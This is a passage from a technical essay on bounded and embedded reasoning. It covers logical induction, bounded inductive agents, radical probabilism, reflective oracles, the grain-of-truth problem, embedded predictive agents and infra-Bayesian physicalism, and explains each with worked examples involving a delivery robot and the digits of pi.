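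*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) recounts the history of this problem, which I. J. Good recognized in 1950. In 1964 Haim Gaifman worked out the conditions under which probabilities over all the sentences of a formal language are coherent, which gave limited reasoners a standard to approach. Ian Hacking looked for weaker rules in 1967. One such rule requires the agent to satisfy the inequality only once it has proved that $A$ implies $B$. This removes the contradiction but gives no guidance on how probable $B$ should be before the proof.

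The usual defence of the rules, that an agent who breaks them will accept bets that guarantee a loss, doesn't help either. Anyone who has computed the digit can sell the robot a losing ticket for 50 cents, so the robot would already have to be omniscient to be safe from such bets.

### Why updating on proofs need not settle anything

One compromise is to start with a computable prior over mathematical statements and apply Bayes' rule whenever someone proves a theorem, but this prior is again misspecified, since it contains no correct hypothesis. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. MIRI infers that no computable probability distribution is consistent with everything such axioms imply.

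A short calculation shows how this keeps beliefs moving. The agent gives an undecidable statement $A$ a probability of one half. Someone proves that $A$ implies $B$, to which the agent had given even odds if $A$ is true. The agent discards the cases in which $A$ is true and $B$ false, so $A$ loses half its weight and its probability becomes

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.5}=\frac13$$

Next, someone proves that the negation of $A$ implies $C$. The agent had given $C$ even odds if $A$ is false, so the negation also loses half its weight, and the probability of $A$ returns to one half.

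There is always another theorem of this kind to prove. Otherwise the agent's prior would give every consequence of $A$ a probability above 1/2, and it could serve as a program that separates the statements $A$ and the axioms prove from those they refute, but no such program can exist. Someone who chooses which proofs to show the agent can therefore push its belief in $A$ up and down forever, using only true theorems. Abram Demski adds that an ordinary stream of proofs, which nobody has selected, also keeps shifting the probability by amounts that matter. Some priors avoid the problem, but he argues that all such priors must be very crude.

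### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction gives up conditioning and keeps a weakened version of the argument from bets. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents is a probability of 70%. Each day goes as follows:

1. A slow but reliable process publishes the theorems found so far. On day $n$ these might be all the theorems with proofs of at most $n$ characters.
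2. Each trader writes down a strategy, which turns the history of prices, including today's, into orders to buy and sell. A trader is a program whose running time is polynomial in $n$.
3. The agent sets today's prices for a finite list of statements.
4. The traders buy and sell at those prices.

Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" is priced at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 40, the trader will have risked at most $20. Each share is then worth a dollar, and the trader gains another 50 cents a day for as long as the price stays at 50 cents.

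A trader exploits the market if it makes unlimited gains at limited risk. To define this, let $D_n$ be the theorems published by day $n$ and $T_i$ the trader's orders on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives. A world $W$ is an assignment of true or false to every statement, and $W(\cdot)$ is what a set of holdings is worth in that world. The trader exploits the market if the set

$$\Big\{W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big):\ n\ge 1,\ W\text{ propositionally consistent with }D_n\Big\}$$

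has a lower limit but no upper limit. "Propositionally consistent" means only that the world contains the published theorems and respects "and", "or" and "not". The agent can check this for any finite list of statements. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Valuing shares by possible worlds rather than by proofs matters for statements that can never be proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* gives an example in which the axioms prove "$A$ or $B$" but neither $A$ nor $B$. If a share of $A$ costs 20 cents and a share of $B$ costs 30 cents, ten of each cost $5. Once "$A$ or $B$" is proved, these shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining world, although neither $A$ nor $B$ will ever be proved or refuted. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) makes the related point that prices in a market that paid out only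 on proof would merely forecast provability. Shares in an undecidable statement and in its negation would both be worth nothing, although the probabilities of the two should add up to one.

### Budgets and the fixed point

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes such prices. It numbers the traders and starts considering one more each day. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could make a copy lose more than its budget in some world that is still possible. The copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ gets a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, and the algorithm adds up the weighted orders as if they came from one firm. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that.

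The algorithm now looks for prices at which the firm has nothing to gain. For a single statement with price $p$, one part of the firm might want to buy $2(0.7-p)$ shares and another $0.4-p$ shares, where a negative number means selling. At 60 cents the first part buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so the orders cancel. With many statements, suppose each price rises by the number of shares the firm wants to buy or falls by the number it wants to sell, but always stays between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices the firm buys only shares priced at \$1 and sells only shares priced at \$0, so it can't profit in any world.

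The theorem requires orders that change continuously with prices, because otherwise there may be no price at which a trader's orders vanish. For example, let $\chi$ be the statement "today's price of $\chi$ is below 50 cents". A trader who bought $\chi$ at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price would trade at every price. If the trader's orders instead shrink smoothly near 50 cents, there is a price at which they vanish.

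The algorithm only approximates the fixed point, but closely enough that the firm gains less than $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, and so less than a dollar over all time. If some trader could exploit the prices, its copy with a large enough budget would never reach its limit. That copy would make unlimited gains, and so would the firm, since the other traders in it can lose at most $2 in total. But the firm makes less than a dollar, so no trader can exploit the prices.

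### The digit of pi

The robot could now price "digit number $2^n$ is odd" on day $n$, long before anyone computes the digit. Suppose its price stays at 70 cents. A trader with one dollar can bet a tenth of its wealth on "even" at 30 cents a share, wait until someone has computed the digit, and bet again. It loses 10% of its wealth when the digit is odd and gains 23% when it is even, so a win and a loss together leave it 11% richer. If about half the digits are odd, its wealth grows without bound, though it never risks more than its original dollar. So the price can't stay at 70 cents. Similar traders rule out every other price except 50 cents, at least in the long run.

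This assumes the traders can't predict the digits, which nobody has proved. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) write that, as far as they know, it is an open question whether one can guess the $n$th digit better than chance in fewer than about $n$ steps. If a fast method exists, some trader on the list uses it, and the robot's prices will come to reflect that method instead. Once the digit is known, its price moves to 0 or 1.

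### What follows from the criterion

The same kind of argument proves most of the main theorems. If prices lacked the property the theorem describes, some trader could exploit them.

The price of every statement converges. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Convergence isn't guaranteed for the agent that conditions on proofs. In the limit, theorems have a price of 1, refutable statements have a price of 0, and undecidable statements have prices strictly between 0 and 1. All the limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution in Gaifman's sense.

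*Patterns ahead of proof.* Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and the program takes ten times as long on each successive input. Proving the claim for the first input takes a day, for the second ten days, and for the tenth a billion days. The statement for each input is quick to write down, so a trader can buy it while its price is low. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the $n$th statement on day $n$ therefore approaches 1, however long after day $n$ its proof arrives. They compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

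Among decidable statements to which the agent assigns a probability of about 80%, the share that are true approaches 80% if it converges at all. It may not converge when statements come in groups that are true or false together. Suppose there are blocks of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 statements, and a single distant digit for each block decides whether its statements are all true or all false. A probability of 50% is right for each statement, but if the last block turns out true, at least 90% of the 1,111 statements are true and the agent looks badly calibrated. The theorem then guarantees only that the share of true statements keeps returning close to the assigned probability. The guarantees are stronger when the agent learns whether each statement is true before it has to assign a probability to the next.

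The market lacks a property Gaifman wanted, which is that belief in "every number has this property" should approach certainty as the agent checks more and more numbers. For the program with three outputs, the price of each single case approaches 1, but the price of the general statement may settle well below 1. No computable method can have Gaifman's property and also be coherent in the limit, so the limitation comes from computability and not from a defect in the market.

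### What the criterion leaves open

All these guarantees concern the long run. For any margin of error, the prices eventually stay within it, but the theorems put no useful limit on how long that takes. A logical inductor remains one even if the prices of its first million days are replaced with nonsense, because no trader can make unlimited gains in a million days. The guarantees therefore give the robot no assurance about its prediction of where the lift will be tomorrow.

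The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run in practice, because it finds its prices by trying one list after another. With only 20 statements, each priced to the nearest cent, there are about $10^{40}$ lists to try. It also spreads its effort over all the statements it encounters without estimating the value of each computation, so the robot can't direct that effort to statements about the lift. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no working estimate of how much computing a given task needs. The theory is therefore mostly useful as a definition. It shows that one can state a coherent standard for uncertain reasoning about mathematics, and that a computable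 process can meet it.

### Hypotheses that bid for control

Prices alone don't choose anything. Oesterheld and colleagues carry the idea over to an agent that faces one decision after another and gets a reward between 0 and 1 each time. A hypothesis in their theory recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent picks an option and states its own estimate of the reward. It counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

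- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by doing what it recommends. The total reward in those tests, minus the total promised, must fall without limit.

An agent may thus ignore a hypothesis that predicts high reward only if it has tried the hypothesis and received less than predicted. The main example is again pi. At each step $t$, the agent can take a sure reward $x_t$ or a gamble that gives a reward of 1 if binary digit number $2^t$ of pi is 1 and nothing if it is 0.

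1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises exactly $x_t$. Tests can't count against it, so from some point on the agent's estimate must be at least $x_t$.
2. Another always recommends the gamble and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests pay 0.5 on average, and the hypothesis gains 0.01 per test. The agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same goes for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.
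3. The agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, so it must really earn the larger of $x_t$ and one half. The only way to do that is to gamble when $x_t$ is below one half and take the sure reward when it is above, with exceptions that become negligible.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by auctioning off each decision among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account and can bid up to the reward it promises, but no more than its account holds. The highest bidder pays its bid, controls the decision and receives the reward, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate. A hypothesis that bids 0.8 and earns 0.5 loses 0.3. Small allowances let each hypothesis recover and bid again infinitely often, but the average total handed out per round shrinks to zero. Every overestimate comes out of a hypothesis's account, so the agent's average overestimate also shrinks to zero.

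The approach also handles a problem on which no agent can both know the value of every option and always take the best one. The first option always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option on this problem, and 0 if it doesn't. Whichever option the agent takes, the other is worth more. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first option nearly every time, because the hypothesis that predicts 0.5 for it is always right, while any hypothesis that predicts 1 for the second option earns 0 whenever the agent tests it.

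These guarantees also apply only in the long run, so the agent may bet badly on the digits of pi at first. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that nobody could have a theory of how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem. Their agent is deliberately short-sighted. It learns which option brings the highest reward in the present decision and ignores the effects on later ones, so a robot built this way would drain its battery to deliver one more parcel.

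### Changing one's mind without new evidence

In logical induction, yesterday's probabilities give way to today's without any conditioning. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already argued, for ordinary observations, that rational belief change need not be conditioning on a proposition. Bayes' rule applies when the agent becomes certain of something. But a glimpse of a door in poor light may simply raise the robot's probability that it is open from 50% to 60%, with no statement of which the robot is now certain. Jeffrey's rule for such cases keeps the conditional probabilities and changes the rest. If $B$ is "the door is open" and $A$ is any other statement, then

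$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=P(A\mid B)\,P_{\text{new}}(B)+P(A\mid\text{not }B)\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{not }B)$$

Let $A$ be "the caretaker is on duty", with a probability of 0.8 if the door is open and 0.2 if it is shut. The glimpse raises the probability of $A$ from 0.50 to 0.56. If a second glimpse, of the caretaker's coat, then sets it to 0.60, the probability that the door is open rises from 0.60 to 0.62. In the opposite order, the probability that the door is open ends at 0.60 and that of $A$ at 0.62. Unlike conditioning on two propositions, this rule gives results that depend on the order of the updates.

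Jeffrey didn't regard even this rule as compulsory, and his wider view, radical probabilism, allows any change of belief that meets certain conditions over time. A Bayesian can answer that the robot should condition on what it knows for certain, such as the exact signal from its camera. Doing so is often good engineering, but the robot then needs a model of how every possible scene, lens fault and loose cable would affect the signal.

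Demski thinks the stronger case for Jeffrey's view is that thinking alone can change beliefs. Someone may sleep on a problem and wake up with a firmer opinion, having observed nothing. Similarly, a logical inductor sets its new prices by balancing all its traders against each other. Demski accepts that one can always describe such a change afterwards as conditioning on some unnamed piece of evidence. But one can work out the strength of that evidence only from the new prices, so Bayes' rule plays no part in calculating them.

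Such an agent still can't believe whatever it likes, because its present belief has to equal the average of the beliefs it expects to have later. If it prices a statement at 50 cents today and expects an average price of 70 cents tomorrow, a bookmaker who knows this will buy today and sell tomorrow. Demski's version also requires beliefs to converge and to be calibrated, in the senses already described for logical inductors. The coin-watching agent with two false hypotheses followed Bayes' rule exactly, but its beliefs neither converged nor were calibrated. Radical probabilism thus allows updates that Bayesianism forbids, but it requires more of an agent's beliefs in the long run.

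### Computations as observations

Infra-Bayesianism also departs from Bayes, but it keeps a fixed update rule. In an online exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, Demski suggested that radical probabilism and infra-Bayesianism generalize Bayesianism in separate ways, and that a full theory should include both. He compared radical probabilism to a market in beliefs, and infra-Bayesianism to a market whose buying and selling prices differ.

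Kosoy thinks the second framework can incorporate the first. In her proposal, the agent's environment includes a computer, and the agent treats the results of computations as observations like any other. When the robot runs part of the lift program, its beliefs about the lift change although nothing in the building has changed. This is a normal update on evidence from the computer, but it would seem to have no reason to someone who looked only at the robot's beliefs about the building.

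Demski replied that this still imposes one update rule, which rationality may not require, and that modelling a piece of reasoning from outside could take far more computation than doing it. Kosoy agreed that treating every computation as a black box would be inefficient, and suggested hypotheses that are partly black-box and partly explicit.

They also disagreed about the traders. Kosoy asked why an agent should care about bets that nobody in its environment can offer, since good beliefs matter only because they lead to good actions. Demski agreed that this is a weakness of the theory, but defended the theory because so many desirable properties follow from its one criterion. Kosoy, for her part, only hoped that efficient algorithms exist for rich enough sets of hypotheses. Neither claimed to have the combined theory. Until someone produces it, her objection seems to me harder to answer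 for an agent that has to act, and his for an agent that has to limit how much it thinks.

### Traders as scientific models

Richard Ngo (2024) came to logical induction from the philosophy of science. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, he argued that assigning probabilities to statements that are simply true or false works only in narrow domains, and that it is better to give models degrees of truth. John Wentworth objected that vague statements have several possible meanings, which a Bayesian can represent with a latent variable. Ngo gave the counterexample of a friend saying that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. If the friend has never considered whether people uploaded to computers would count as human, he argued, there is no fact about what the statement meant. Wentworth answered that a latent variable can stay uncertain even when the agent knows every physical fact. For example, knowing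 the speed of every particle in a gas still leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature parameter in a model of the gas.

In 2026 Ngo proposed that the wealth of traders in logical induction already serves as something like a degree of truth. Like scientific theories, traders can specialize. A trader that detects when "$A$ or $B$" is cheaper than $A$ can profit from the difference without estimating how likely $A$ is. In this respect traders are partial models, and several can be right at once, whereas Bayesian hypotheses must share a total probability of one. Most traders, like most theories, have not yet been considered.

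Ngo listed several ways the comparison fails. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, and they still counted the explanation as strong evidence for the theory, but a trader that joins the market late earns nothing for explaining old prices. Scientists also fix one wrong part of a theory and let the theory keep most of its credit, while a repaired trader starts over. Ngo suggested letting traders invest in each other or pass on their wealth, though he wasn't sure which additions of this kind matter.

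Ngo acknowledged that wealth is also rivalrous. If a good theory divides its money among 100 slight variants, each variant has a hundredth of the influence, even though it is about as true as the original. The largest profits come from betting against the consensus, so a theory that does this and is right once may end up richer than one that follows the consensus and is right more often.

One reader replied that the wealth in Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm starts out partly arbitrary. The proof works for any computable ordering of the traders, but with the weights given earlier, the first trader has 512 times the weight of the tenth for the same budget. The algorithm also keeps computing every trader it has started to consider, however badly that trader has done. The reader thought Oesterheld and colleagues' auction fits Ngo's idea better, because a hypothesis with no money left drops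 out and the agent stops computing it.

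## Models that include the agent

An agent has to predict a world that includes its own choices and the choices of other agents that are trying to predict what it will do.

### Two players who simulate each other

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar if the coins match, and Ben wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are computer programs with access to each other's source code. Ann runs a copy of Ben to see what he will play. That copy runs a copy of Ann, which runs another copy of Ben, and so on without end, so neither player ever shows a coin.

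Publishing a definite forecast creates a different problem, because it always gives one of the forecast's readers a reason to make it false. Ben can win by switching if the forecast is that the coins will match, and Ann can win by switching if the forecast is that they will differ.

In matching pennies, if each player is forecast to show heads with probability one half, neither player has a reason to change. These probabilities are the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Classical game theory gets this answer by treating the players as separate from the rest of the world and letting them choose probabilities. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) aims to get the same answer for players that are ordinary parts of their environment.

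### An oracle that may answer at random

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't answer itself. A halting oracle, for example, reports whether an ordinary program will ever finish. It wouldn't help Ann, because it can't in general predict programs that consult it. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that have access to that same oracle.

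Each question names a program $M$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $M$ returns 1 with probability greater than $p$. If $M^O$ is the program running with oracle $O$, the rules are

$$P(M^O=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1,\qquad P(M^O=0)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0$$

where an answer of 1 means yes and 0 means no. When the program is certain to finish, the oracle must answer truthfully unless the probability is exactly $p$. In that case it may answer at random, with any odds. It has more freedom with programs that may run forever. If a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle must say yes for $p$ below 0.3 and no for $p$ above 0.5, but may say anything in between.

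The oracle avoids the liar paradox by randomizing. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself returns 1 with probability greater than 0.3, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would never return 1 if the oracle always answered yes, and would always return 1 if the oracle always answered no. The only consistent oracle answers yes 70% of the time. The program then returns 1 with probability exactly 0.3, and the oracle may randomize only when the probability equals the threshold in the query.

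The existence proof extends this reasoning to all questions at once. A table listing the oracle's chance of saying yes to each question determines how often each program returns 1, and therefore which chances the rules permit. In a tie, the rules permit every chance from 0 to 1. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's to allow a range of outputs for each input, then guarantees that some table lists only chances that the rules permit given that table. Without randomization, the permitted answer would jump straight from yes to no, and there might be no such table.

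Ann can now choose a coin without running Ben's program. Let $q$ be the probability that Ben plays heads.

1. Ann writes a program that returns 1 with probability $\tfrac12(\text{value of heads}-\text{value of tails}+1)$. Heads is worth $q$ to her and tails $1-q$, so this probability is $q$.
2. She asks the oracle whether it exceeds one half, and plays heads if the answer is yes.
3. Ben does the same with his own payoffs. If Ann plays heads with probability $p$, his program returns 1 with probability $1-p$.
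4. If $q$ were above one half, Ann would always play heads, so Ben would always play tails and $q$ would be 0. If $q$ were below one half, Ann would always play tails, so Ben would always play heads and $q$ would be 1. So $q$ must be one half, and the same argument applies to $p$.

All the randomness comes from the oracle, so neither player tosses a coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

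The second half of that result shows how much the outcome depends on the oracle. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Some reflective oracles make both keep left, some make both keep right, and some make them choose at random. Robots that share an oracle of either of the first two kinds never collide, but nothing in their own reasoning explains why they picked the same side.

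### Learning to predict other learners

Ann and Ben knew each other's programs. Players without that knowledge can start with a prior over each other's strategies and learn as they play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that in an infinitely repeated game, such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally on its beliefs and its prior gives some probability to the others' actual strategies. The condition on the prior is called a "grain of truth".

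The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies for which this is possible. When agents model each other, realizability requires the best response to a prior over the class to belong to the class, since the other players will be using best responses too.

Some small classes of strategies contain a best response to any prior over the class. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of the two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such class for this game consists of the strategies that cooperate until some round $t$, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, it may no longer contain the best response. Adding the missing strategy changes the other player's beliefs and so its best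 response, which may then be missing too.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the class of everything that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. This class contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies for agents whose priors cover the whole class. AIXI's class of computable environments does not contain the optimal strategies for agents whose priors cover it.

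A grain of truth isn't enough if the players must also learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Ann repeats heads, heads, tails and Ben always plays heads. Ann wins two thirds of the rounds, although she would win them all if she always played heads. Each player's prior gives high probability to never earning anything again after departing from their routine, so neither experiments.

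Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this trap if the agent follows each hypothesis it draws for long enough before drawing another. Let $V^*(h)$ be the best value a player could achieve after history $h$, given what the others do, and $V^\pi(h)$ the value of its actual policy. The main theorem states that if all the players use Thompson sampling, then in any computable game and for every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that

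$$V^*(h)-V^\pi(h)<\varepsilon$$

approaches 1 for each player. The players needn't know the game or even that other players exist. The theorem doesn't say how long this takes, and the players may remain wrong about situations that never arise.

### How far the oracle can be computed

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers so that they converge on the oracle's. There is no way to tell how close they are at any stage. At stage $k$ the program builds a table of answers to the first $k$ questions, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs each program in those questions for $k$ steps to check that the answers don't break the rules, then extends the table to one more question. If no extension works, it backtracks. At stage ten there are already about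 $10^{30}$ possible tables.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend these oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs. They also write that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly. That problem concerns Bayesian players in a known repeated game. They supply the missing construction and prove that such players, using limit-computable strategies, eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

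Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no rich class could work. Dean Foster and Peyton Young, for example, showed that players of a game like matching pennies almost surely fail to learn to predict each other if a small random amount is added to each payoff. A rational player randomizes only when two options are worth exactly the same, and random payoffs almost never allow that. The theorem does not apply to Wyeth and colleagues' class because the class excludes arbitrary real-valued payoffs, and because the oracle can make the two options exactly equal by adjusting how it treats programs that never finish. However, an agent with its own approximate oracle could not count on such precise adjustments.

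The players also have to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents but more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself. They speculate that it might also suit members of a common culture or parts of one mind.

### Learning about others from one's own behaviour

In these results, each player still has a model of everything except itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, include the agent's own actions among the things it predicts. Their hypotheses, called universes, assign probabilities to the whole sequence of actions and observations. The agent updates on both. After history $h$ and action $a$, the weight of universe $\lambda$ and the forecast of the next observation $e$ are

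$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad \rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a)$$

where $\rho$ is the weighted average of the universes. Its forecasts of actions are the agent's self-model.

Suppose the delivery robot knows that another robot in the building is the same model. When it finds itself turning right at a blocked junction, it gives more weight to universes in which this model turns right. It therefore expects the other robot to turn right too, even if it has never seen that robot at a junction. Self-AIXI, an earlier design, also predicts its own actions but keeps those beliefs separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it would learn nothing about the other robot from its own turn.

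This changes what the agent does in a prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent. Suppose each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose also that the agent thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and 90% likely to do the same as the other agent.

| | Expected reward if it cooperates | Expected reward if it defects |
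|---|---|---|
| Its action is evidence about the other robot | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Its action is not evidence | 1.0 | 2.0 |

An embedded best response conditions on the action, as in the first row, so the robot cooperates. With these payoffs, it cooperates whenever the chance of a match is above 75%. This is evidential decision theory, and a causal decision theorist would object that the robot's choice doesn't affect what the other robot does. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it provides ways to reach cooperation, and partly because current machine-learning prediction models estimate such conditional probabilities.

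They measure the similarity between the agent's policy $\pi$ and its environment $\nu$ by

$$\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

which averages 0.53 bits in the example. If the average is zero, the agent behaves exactly like one with separate models. They also prove that it is always positive under a universal simplicity prior. Two copies of a 1,000-bit program take little more than 1,000 bits to describe and two unrelated ones take about 2,000, so universes that contain similar agents get more weight.

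The main convergence theorem assumes that the agent's average over universes has a grain of truth, where the true universe now includes the agent itself. The agent's forecasts of both its actions and its observations then converge to the true probabilities. For best responses to be well defined, the average must also give every possible history some probability. The equilibria that follow depend on the setting, and all are approximate:

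| | Agents with a separate model of the environment | Embedded agents |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games with visible actions | Nash | Subjective embedded; embedded under extra conditions |
| General environments, partly hidden | Subjective correlated | Subjective correlated embedded |

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent follows the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, including those about how similar the other agents are to it. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given the true similarities. An equilibrium is "correlated" if the agents' choices can be linked through related signals.

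After 100 rounds of mutual defection, the hypotheses "the other robot does whatever I do" and "the other robot always defects" fit the record equally well. Cooperating is the better choice under the first, and defecting is better under the second. More rounds of mutual defection would fit both hypotheses too, so whether the robots ever cooperate may depend on their prior beliefs.

The theorem also needs a class of universes that contains the agent. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can supply one. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and prove that it exists. It predicts universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor.

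### Finding the agent in a physical theory

A universe in this framework is still a record of one agent's actions and observations, but physics doesn't describe the world that way. A complete physical description of the robot's building would include the state of every camera without identifying which one is the robot's.

Suppose the building has 1,024 cameras, and 768 of them are pointing at an open door. The physical theory alone gives no probability that the robot will see an open door, because that also depends on which camera is the robot's. If it is camera number 17, the probability is 0 or 1. If it is equally likely to be any of the cameras, the probability is three quarters. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), Rob Bensinger called the missing claim about which camera is the robot's a bridge hypothesis, because it connects an agent's observations to the physical events that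 make them up. Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent can learn from data while treating itself, its observations and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world.

Solomonoff induction includes the bridge implicitly. Its programs have to print the agent's observations, so a program that simulates physics also needs code that finds the agent and reads its sensors. A prior that favours short programs therefore penalizes worlds in which the agent is hard to find. Suppose theory A has laws of 500 bits and needs 100 more to locate the robot, while theory B has laws of 550 bits and puts the robot at the centre, where locating it takes almost no extra bits. The prior favours B by about $2^{50}$ to one, although its laws are more complicated. The bridge can also stop working when the agent's hardware changes. If the code reads "the chip in socket 17" and a technician moves the robot's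 camera to socket 18, the program will still base its predictions on socket 17.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy proposed deriving the bridge from the hypothesis instead of adding it by hand. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of joint beliefs about physics and what programs output, represented by a mathematical object related to infradistributions. It describes the world from outside and gives no observer a special place.

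A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the physical world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if the physical facts would be different if the program's output were different. The world runs the robot's navigation program in this sense, because the program's output determines which way the wheels turn. A brick in the wall doesn't run that program, since the brick would be the same whatever the output. The agent knows its own source code, so it can look for places where the world runs that code on the observations it has had. It doesn't need a separate claim about a camera or a socket.

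The agent's goals must also be about which programs run and what they output. Such goals can survive an ontological crisis, because programs don't disappear when the agent replaces its theory of physics. But someone who wants parcels in the post room would have to restate that wish in terms of computations, and it isn't obvious how.

The theory also restricts goals through its monotonicity principle, under which running an additional program can never make things worse. This follows from the bridge transform, which lets a hypothesis imply that the world runs a certain program but never rule out that it runs others too. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore assigns no value to preventing a program from running.

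If minds are programs, the restriction means that the agent may prefer a happy life to a miserable one but can't regard a life of pure suffering as worse than no life at all. Most people would reject that, and many think preventing such lives is among the most important things anyone can do. It seems natural to take the principle as a sign that the theory's test for which programs are running is incomplete, since people do seem able to care that something doesn't happen. One could instead accept the principle to keep a theory that needs no hand-made bridge, though that seems less natural.

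### Self-reference and computing time

None of these theories limits the agent's computation to what a real machine could do. Reflective oracles and the reflective universal inductor remove the contradictions of mutual prediction, but agents that use them still average over an infinite class of hypotheses. Limit-computability doesn't make these agents feasible, because it sets no bound on how long the approximations take to converge. Infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses where the agent is in the world but also leaves computing time unlimited.

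Some of Meulemans and colleagues' agents plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and use the self-model to predict what they will do after that. As the self-model learns to predict the results of this planning, the agent in effect looks further ahead, and under additional assumptions its behaviour approaches that of an agent with unlimited foresight. But the agent still needs exact forecasts from its average over universes.

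Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find consistent answers with a finite calculation, by solving an ordinary game. This works when the agents need answers to only a few questions, and the programs involved ask only about each other and consult the oracle a limited number of times. With $n$ questions and at most $B$ consultations per program, the game has $n(2B+1)$ players with two options each, so two questions and two consultations give ten players. No fast method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in every game of this kind, so the computation required may grow steeply as the agents ask more about each other.
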